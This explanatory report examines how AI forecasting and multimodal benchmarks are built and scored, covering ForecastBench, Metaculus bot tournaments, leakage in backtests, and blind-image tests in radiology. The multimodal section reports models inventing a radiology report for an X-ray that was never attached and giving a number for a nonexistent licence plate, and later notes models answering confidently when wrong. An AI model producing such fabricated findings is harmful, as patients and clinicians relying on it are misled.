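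This makes the market score a measure of how much a forecaster adds to the price, which is what Paleka and colleagues had recommended for tests where models can look the price up. But the published index doesn't show what a forecaster would score by adding nothing. Dominus calculates that a model could get 70.9% by submitting the price in its prompt unchanged. FRI's baseline models had a median of 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it. A reader who compares 68.1% with the 50% for coin-flip forecasts will see considerable skill, even though copying the price would have scored higher. Some models do little more than copy the price, such as GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

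The index can also change even if all the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August because newly resolved questions raised the average difficulty that FRI adds back. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit, so a batch of hard questions makes forecasters look better against the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions made very little difference, changing the result from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

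### Why not use past events?

Waiting for answers is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved and try to withhold from the model any information from after some earlier date. This method, called backtesting, gives results the same day. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which later information can leak into the test.

One problem with backtests is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A 2025 backtest could include this question because its answer was known by then. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". Similarly, a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues included the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could be used only because the answer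 was already "yes". At least 3.8% of that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of PROPHET, a 2025 dataset.

Writing the questions afterwards from news reports is worse, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple programs that pick up patterns in the wording correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset that included this question.

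Search engines can also leak answers, even when results are restricted to dates before the event. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to between January and September of that year. They still got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and advertisements and sidebars show current news.

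Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then. A filter can remove pages that mention later events, but it can't correct the ranking, and it may make the test too easy by removing articles that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

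The third leak is the model's memory. Developers publish a training cut-off to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but it does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cut-off for GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, the 15th. They admit that this may have been a good guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting. Testing only on events after a model's release is safer, but it brings back most of the wait for answers.

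As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, the leaks don't prove that any published result is wrong. If every model benefits equally from them, a backtest may still rank the models correctly. But a backtest is much weaker evidence that a model forecasts as well as people did, because those people didn't know what would happen.

Researchers have continued to work on replays, recently in *Hindcast*, by Ye and colleagues, and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). Other replays use copies of the relevant web pages saved in advance, so that no later information can get in. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out the drawback that a model can search only what somebody thought to save. Replays are useful for improving a system quickly, but a claim about how well it forecasts needs a live test.

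### Other live tests

Prophet Arena also takes its questions from prediction markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes how its organisers gather background information on each event, give it to every model, and collect forecasts at several times before the event. A better score therefore means that a model made better use of the same evidence, but the test does not measure whether a model can find that evidence.

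In FutureX, by contrast, the systems search for information themselves. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes weekly rounds with four levels of difficulty, from choices among a few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities. The levels count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total score, so a system that scores 80, 60, 40 and 20 on them gets 40 overall, compared with an unweighted average of 50.

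Metaculus runs FutureEval, which includes a model leaderboard and tournaments. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the leaderboard tests each model with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions. In the tournaments, outside developers enter their own bots, and a team of professional forecasters provides the human baseline. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Each season offers $50,000 in prizes for 300–500 questions, or $100–$167 per question, compared with $200 per question for HLE.

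| Test | Source of questions | Time to the answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Prediction platforms and templates filled from datasets | A week to ten years | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |
| Prophet Arena | Prediction markets | Varies, with repeated forecasts before each event | Brier score by default |
| FutureX | New questions each week | Days or weeks | Weighted total over four levels |
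| FutureEval tournaments | Metaculus and questions written for the tournament | Up to about four months in spring 2026 | Comparison with other forecasters' scores |
| MiniBench (part of FutureEval) | About 60 automatically written questions | Within a two-week tournament | Tournament ranking |

FutureEval's model leaderboard bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. This penalises extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance rather than 10%, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. A model that is usually good but sometimes extremely overconfident can therefore rank well on Prophet Arena and badly on FutureEval.

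ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, although FRI planned to add numerical ones in autumn 2026. Metaculus also uses multiple-choice and numerical questions, and the professionals tend to beat bots by more on those. The apparent gap between people and machines therefore depends partly on which kinds of question a test uses.

### How many separate questions are there?

Forecasting tests look large, but many of their questions depend on the same events. Suppose a round has 50 questions about whether particular shares will rise, and the whole stock market falls that week. A forecaster who happened to be gloomy will do well on nearly all of them. If the scores within a group of m related questions have an average correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only about:

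n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 50 share questions carry as much information as about three independent questions.

Prophet Arena's dataset had 72,136 markets, but they belonged to 1,367 events, or about 53 markets per event. If the correlation between markets within an event were 0.5, the dataset would provide about as much information as 2,700 independent questions. In ForecastBench's original design, each model made about 11,250 forecasts per round, according to its 2025 slides. All of these forecasts came from 500 basic questions, repeated for different dates and combined in pairs.

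The human baseline rests on even fewer questions. Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters, but their survey contained only about 110 different ones. Five of the eight forecast dates had passed by August 2026, so most of the 521 must be the same questions at different dates. The other half of the overall score comes from 57 market questions. Dominus gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' advantage over the market on those questions. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the questions as independent.

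Questions that resolve quickly provide a larger sample of separate periods. In a year, 26 fortnightly rounds of seven-day questions cover 26 separate weeks. If the questions ran for 90 days instead, the rounds would overlap and cover only about four separate periods. But a test made up of short questions mainly measures short-range forecasting. When a new system enters ForecastBench's main ranking after 50 days, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. The ten-year forecasts from July 2024 will resolve in 2034, when the models that made them will be long out of use.

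Correlated questions also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one party's victory as certain has a worse expected score of 0.5, but scores a perfect 0 half the time. If enough gamblers enter, one of them will almost certainly come first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said afterwards that he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

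Paleka and colleagues found no clear evidence that language models do this, and doubted that the models' forecasts were consistent enough. But a developer who submits many versions and advertises the best one will get the same result unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring each system over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different questions, so that no single election or market crash decides the ranking. ForecastBench's fortnightly rounds can provide this for a system that keeps entering for a year or more, but not for one that has just completed its first 50 days.

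## Do AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters?

The best AI systems now score about as well as top human forecasters on ForecastBench and in Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals. Neither test has enough questions to show that AI systems and top human forecasters are equally good, and the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024.

### ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026

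Superforecasters clearly led the first ForecastBench results, which Karger and colleagues published in 2024. The median forecast from members of the public came second, ahead of every language model. When Bastani and colleagues updated the results in October 2025, the median public forecast had dropped to 22nd place, but superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). Compared with always forecasting 50%, the superforecasters were 68% closer to a perfect score and GPT-4.5 was 60% closer.

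The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Bastani and colleagues extended that trend in a straight line and projected that models would match the best human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Their separate projections for the two halves of the test were June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, probably because different models led on each half.

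In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It named four entries whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The best was from Cassi AI, with a p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

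AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard, which covered only those questions. Cassi's system and one anonymous entry had also passed them on market questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was still in the top row of the overall table that FRI posted with its announcement (reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville, 2026).

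Parity came about four months before the projected date, well within the interval. This is only a partial success for the projection because the models in the 2025 data mostly had simple prompts and no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for information and combines several models.

### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large, in the same direction, would occur by chance 41% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and the p-values for all four entries are well above that.

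A large p-value can also mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. Suppose one forecaster beats another on 6 questions out of 10. If the two were equally good, the first would still win at least 6 about 38% of the time, so the p-value is 0.38. If the first forecaster won the same share of 1,000 independent questions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers have to decide how large a difference they would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. ForecastBench has far too little data to do this on market questions. In Dominus's analysis of data up to 11 August 2026, Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354).

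Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047. The two estimates come from different questions, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. On that assumption, the interval for the lead runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. Parity is a fair best guess, but on market questions these figures do not rule out a human lead of 0.020, which is as large as the overall gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

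### Objections to the parity claim

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, on 21 July 2024. FRI acknowledges that its comparison is a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. How much the baseline's age affects the comparison will be unknown until FRI publishes the results of the survey planned for autumn 2026.

The age of the baseline could bias the comparison in either direction. Superforecasters have much better AI research tools today than in 2024, so they would probably do better now. But if traders using AI have made market prices more accurate since then, beating the market by the same margin is harder today, and the comparison understates how good the newer systems are.

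Another objection is that dataset questions favour machines. To estimate whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual next month, a forecaster mainly has to look up the figures and calculate how often such increases happen. FRI agrees that language models may have an advantage on such questions, and it regards market questions as in some ways a better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgement about unusual events.

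Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises both objections. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but much of its evidence comes from an FRI survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster in that survey expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the median member of the public. Several superforecasters said that an early AI win would partly reflect the design of the test.

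One respondent also pointed out that, with enough entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the human score by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. FRI's p-values compare each system with the superforecasters separately, so they do not rule this out. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the dataset questions, where 17 entries were ahead, although some came from the same developer and all could have benefited from the same events.

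### Does any forecaster beat the market?

Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. With that many comparisons, some entries will look better or worse than the market by luck, so Dominus used a correction that aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

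Before the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed clearly better than the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would look clearly better by chance.

Dominus argues that these two results deserve attention without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is strong for the superforecasters' result, since they have been the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it ranked high on the same leaderboard, based on much of the same data. The p-value of 0.004 therefore probably overstates the evidence that Cassi's system beats the market.

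Dominus says each forecaster is compared with the price they were shown, but the scores use the price on the day forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one. Some entries that lost to the newer price may have beaten the older price in their prompt. FRI told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison because entrants may use tools, which would let them look up current information. Dominus accepts that FRI had already disclosed the effects the analysis describes, and mainly objects to how other people use the published scores.

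Some AI developers have made money on prediction markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, a startup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a betting exchange. A developer at another startup, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

These profits are consistent with Dominus's results. A ForecastBench entrant is scored on all the questions, while a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, so a system that is less accurate than the market on average could still make money. But the larger gain was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a result that stands out among so many traders is probably partly luck. A 6% gain over about three months is too small to show much either way.

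### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus contests avoid two of the problems with ForecastBench. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten bots answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus chose the bot team by its members' results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on those questions could help a bot join the team but did not count towards the comparison.

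The scores below come from Metaculus and, for the latest season, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
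| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 (estimated from the p-value of 0.935) |

The bots did not catch up at all during the first four contests. They then gained nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. That is about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The questions differed each season, which may account for some of the change.

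The change from spring to summer was not statistically significant. The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. Summer's results are compatible with a lead of about six points for either side.

In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones, where they had been 23 points behind in mid-2025. There were only 21 continuous numerical questions, so this reversal may not last.

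Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus gives these rankings less weight than the team result, because luck is more likely to misplace someone when many individuals are ranked. Combining forecasts helped only when the bots were good. In summer, the average of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten.

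These bots are mostly purpose-built systems. Metaculus also enters its own simpler bots, which give a model a standard prompt and a news summary. In each of five earlier tournaments, at least one of these simpler bots reached the top ten, but none did in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

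### Open tournaments

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. Preseen's system had come third in the spring. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

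The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The tournament also gives points for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours entrants who update their forecasts often. A bot can do that for every question all summer, but most people don't have the time. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has a reason to promote these results, but he calls them "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

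Even if AI systems are only as accurate as people, they are much cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

### Equal accuracy, beating the market and judging novel events

The results moderately support the claim that the best AI systems and the best people are about equally accurate on these mixes of questions. Metaculus provides the better evidence because both teams answered the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench's results are consistent with this, but they rely on the 2024 human forecasts. Neither test supports the claim that AI is now more accurate than the best people.

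There is much less evidence that any AI system is more accurate than the market. The strongest evidence is for Cassi's system, but its result is not statistically significant after correcting for 527 comparisons. The evidence for superforecasters comes from only 57 market questions.

FRI's results on market questions are the main evidence that AI has matched people's judgement of novel events. However, Dominus found that the market price on half of these questions was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Most traders thought they knew the answers, so these questions did little to test judgement. A better test would score people and AI systems separately on questions where the market price was not close to 0% or 100%.

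AI systems have also done worse on less familiar kinds of question. FRI tested them on conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, about a year before its staff spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The staff thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

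Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, a forecast that Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Matching superforecasters may therefore be a low standard for predicting AI progress.

AI has barely been tested on forecasts that span several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage on such forecasts, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

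## What goes wrong with questions about images, video and sound?

Adding a chest X-ray, a film clip or a recording to a text question makes it harder to label. It also creates a new way for the test to fail, because a model may answer correctly without using the image or sound. When testers remove the images from some well-known tests, leading models keep about half to three-quarters of their score.

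### Locating and agreeing on the evidence

A reviewer can't easily check an answer about a video or a scan unless someone has found the evidence and recorded where it is. *VideoACE* (2026) has 1,000 questions about brief actions in 100 videos. The evidence for a typical question lasts 0.9 seconds, compared with 3 seconds in another set of questions on the same videos. One question is how many left-leg kicks land on a body pad. The annotators marked frames at 43.75 and 44.45 seconds as evidence, and a model that samples one frame per second gets only the frame at 44.00 between them. All five models in that example miscounted on a single pass, but counted correctly when they could go back and inspect the clip.

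Models also do poorly at finding abnormalities in medical scans. *ABRA* (2026) tests AI agents on the software that radiologists use to view scans. When the test supplied the finding and the agent only had to enter it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 on annotation tasks. When they had to find the abnormality themselves, they scored 0.02 and 0.03, and the best of the listed models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25.

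People also disagree about what a clip shows. For *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test on feature films, two annotators separately checked 150 questions and the 494 factual claims in the answers. Both wanted to keep the question and its answer in 76.7% of cases, and both thought the linked evidence was sufficient for 75.5% of the claims. The questions came from screenplays, so some claims may have been true in the script but hard to see on screen.

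### Licences and patient privacy

An expert can write a text question from scratch, but an image usually belongs to a hospital, a publisher or a film studio. Test makers who can't get permission tend to use material already free online, which raises the risk of contamination. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) note in *Mirage* that VQA-RAD, a common radiology test, takes its images from an open database called MedPix.

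The alternative is to keep the images private, as Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) does. This guards against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Patient scans also need de-identifying, since a name can appear in the file's header or in the image itself. Many public collections hold reduced copies of the original hospital files, without some of the detail a radiologist would have had.

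Testing a commercial model means sending the scans to the company that runs it. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) describe turning off data sharing on each platform, using temporary chats where they could, and deleting each conversation before starting the next case.

### The blind test

In a blind test, a model gets the same question and answer options without the image. The result is its blind score, and its normal score minus its blind score is the gain due to the image.

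Take an invented test with 100 four-option questions about photographs of skin conditions. A model gets 80 right with the photographs and 50 right without them, so the gain is 30 points. But random guessing alone would get 25 right, so the score needs the same correction as that of GPQA's non-experts. The share of questions the model has worked out is:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

That gives 33 questions worked out from the text alone and 73 with the photographs. The photographs helped with 40 questions, which is more than the raw gain.

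Many researchers instead divide the blind score by the normal score, which here gives 63%. This ratio makes a test look worse than it is, because it counts lucky guesses as evidence of a shortcut. If the text contained no clues, the model would still get 25 right by guessing, and the ratio would be 31%.

### From MMMU to MMMU-Pro

The best-known case is MMMU, a collection of about 11,500 college-level questions with images. According to *MMMU* (2023), 50 college students gathered them from websites, textbooks and lecture materials. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image.

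Some of the questions barely needed a picture. One showed a cartoon about the Grange, a 19th-century American farmers' organisation, and asked which group supported it most strongly, with "Western farmers" among the options. Another asked for the five stages of a viral infection in a diagram, but a model that knew the standard order could pick the right option without seeing it.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove questions that models can answer without the image. The researchers had four text-only models attempt each question ten times, and dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to ten, and removed another 70 whose images had little to do with the question. A second version of the test puts the whole question inside a screenshot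 or photograph, so the model has to read it from the picture.

GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with ten. By the formula above, fewer lucky guesses would account for about half of that drop. The rest probably came from the extra wrong answers, which made elimination harder. The expert scores of 73% to 85% are estimates based on the original MMMU, because Yue and colleagues considered a new human evaluation too slow and costly.

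The filter worked against 2024 models, but newer models can answer many of the remaining questions blind, without seeing the images. The table shows Asadi and colleagues' results for MMMU-Pro and two medical tests, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA (on microscope images). The blind percentages are calculated from their counts of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Blind score | With images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
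| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 |

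Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question, in which case GPT-5.1 worked out about 31% of the answers from the text. If they used the ten-option version, the figure would be about 40%.

They also say that the blind score was larger than the gain for every model on every test, but their own counts show two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical tests. That model had the lowest blind score and the highest normal score on all three tests, so it gained the most from the images.

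A model's explanation doesn't show whether it used the image. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray that they had not attached, it wrote a structured radiology report and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number for a licence plate that didn't exist.

The wording of the prompt affects the blind score. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when the prompt said the image was missing and told it to guess. Some models refuse to answer, which can push their score below chance. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images on medical questions where guessing would give 20%, because it often refused to answer. Testers should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers.

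### Medical questions without the scan

The medical questions in that study needed an image, since the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Even so, the other models scored well above 20% without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with it. On a Japanese radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

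The most extreme result concerns ReXVQA, which has about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 of the questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many of the answers could be worked out from the way the questions were written. The comparison with radiologists is not a measure of skill at reading X-rays, because they had not studied 100,000 practice questions.

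Images matter more in some other medical tests. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses real online consultations from China. Leading models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 when given only the text, and 14 to 20 points higher when also given the patients' images.

A high blind score means the test is flawed. It doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. A test with a low blind score can still be flawed, because an image can contain its own shortcuts. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for printed text, added annotations and signs of the device used. An arrow pointing at a tumour, for example, shows the model what a radiologist would normally have to find. A blind test can't detect this shortcut because it removes the arrow along with the rest of the image.

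### Removing the shortcuts

Deleting every question that a model answers correctly without the image also deletes good questions on which the model guessed right. Asadi and colleagues propose dropping a question if any tested model gets it right without the image. With three models and four options per question, random guessing alone would remove 58% of a flawless test (1 − 0.75³), or 49% with five options. The method removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three tests in the table, so lucky guesses probably account for a good part of that.

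The surviving questions are also more likely to have wrong answer keys, for the same reason as in HLE's adversarial filtering. On the 240 MicroVQA questions that survived, the three models scored between 15% and 23% when given the images, about what they would get by guessing. Those questions may be extremely hard, or many of their keys may be wrong.

A stricter definition of "answerable" discards fewer valid questions. *VideoKR* (2026) gave three models one random frame from each video and dropped a question only if at least one model answered it correctly in all three attempts. If the models made a new random guess among four options each time, this rule would remove only about 5% of valid questions. The filter kept 1,254 questions from three existing video tests, and experts rewrote another 746 that it had dropped so that they could still be used.

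Another approach is to train a text-only model on part of the test and see how well it does on the rest. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* did this for VSI-Bench, which generates its questions from templates, and the model's score without visual input rose by 17.9 points. Training helped little on MMMU, where models seem to rely on general knowledge instead of patterns in the questions. Removing and rebalancing questions reduces such patterns, but to stop a model from answering with general knowledge, a question writer has to ask about something particular to the image.

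Open-ended questions help too, since there are no options to choose between. The strongest model in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, attempted all 522 tasks three times without the images or videos. It solved 4 every time and 67 at least once, mostly questions with two possible answers. One was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor, which the model could pass by guessing "no".

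### Where radiology labels come from

Most of the labels in the large public collections of chest X-rays, such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, were extracted by software from radiologists' written reports. If a report says "No pneumothorax. Shadowing at the left base, possibly early pneumonia", the software should mark pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as absent and pneumonia as uncertain. This is cheap because the hospital has already paid a radiologist to write the report.

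Software that labels images from radiologists' reports can misread a sentence, for instance by missing the "no". A report may also leave out things that are visible in the image. A radiologist checking the position of a feeding tube may not mention an old rib fracture, and the software will then treat the fracture as absent. Radiologists also know things about the patient that the image doesn't show, so the label may depend on information the model never gets.

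Having several radiologists re-examine the images avoids most of these problems, but it produces much smaller datasets. For example, seventeen radiologists annotated a set of 200 chest X-ray studies from the Radiological Society of North America, which lists the set on its *Publications* page. Half of the studies are held out.

Radiologists sometimes disagree, and the RadLE results give a rough idea of how often this happens on hard cases. Four board-certified radiologists matched the reference diagnosis 83% of the time on average, even though the organisers excluded cases with several plausible diagnoses. If we ignore partial credit and assume the radiologists' errors were independent, any two of them would disagree on roughly 30% of the cases. The true figure is probably lower because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cases, and it is probably lower still in everyday work.

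A biopsy or a later scan can settle some of these disagreements. If three radiologists are split over whether a spot on the lung is cancer, a pathologist can examine a sample of it, or a scan some months later can show whether it has grown. But doctors mostly take biopsies from patients whose scans already look suspicious, so a benchmark built only from those cases leaves out the ordinary ones. Pathologists also disagree, as in the breast biopsy study mentioned earlier. And a biopsy can show that a patient had cancer, but not that anyone could have seen it on the scan, which is what the benchmark tests.

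### Radiology's Last Exam

RadLE was built to be hard, with "spot diagnosis" cases, the kind that separate experienced radiologists from beginners. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions sent in cases, and two board-certified radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets.

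Every case had the same prompt, so the text gave no clues about the patient. The model had to give the single most specific diagnosis, without answer options. An exact diagnosis earned 1 point and a partly correct one earned 0.5.

In the first results from Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), in 2025, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

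The trainees' overall score of 45% doesn't fit Datta and colleagues' own breakdowns, which put trainees between 52% and 59% for every type of scan and every part of the body. The figures by type of scan imply about 56% overall. If that is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees rather than beating them.

The second version has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, or says that it doesn't know. A fully confident answer earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that is fully confident every time and right on 60% of cases gets 400 points. It would get 800 if it said "I don't know" on half of the cases it got wrong.

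By July 2026 the organisers had tested 16 models, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists. At least on these cases, the remaining gap therefore comes mostly from models answering when they should have declined. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

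### Figures and tables in laboratory biology

Biologists get much of their information from figures and tables in papers. LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology research, included two sets of multiple-choice questions about these, FigQA and TableQA. Each question came with an image of the relevant figure or table, so the model didn't have to find it.

Models have since come close to the maximum on parts of LAB-Bench and passed the human score on its questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, but weaker models still fall short. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one of the risk assessments that use LAB-Bench, a coding model and similar open models all scored below human experts on every LAB-Bench evaluation except literature search, where tools helped a great deal.

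The successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has more than 1,900 tasks. People who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related field wrote new questions about 101 figures and 100 tables. They had to make sure that the answer appeared only in the figure, not in the paper's main text or any other source. Other contractors and in-house experts reviewed the questions over several rounds.

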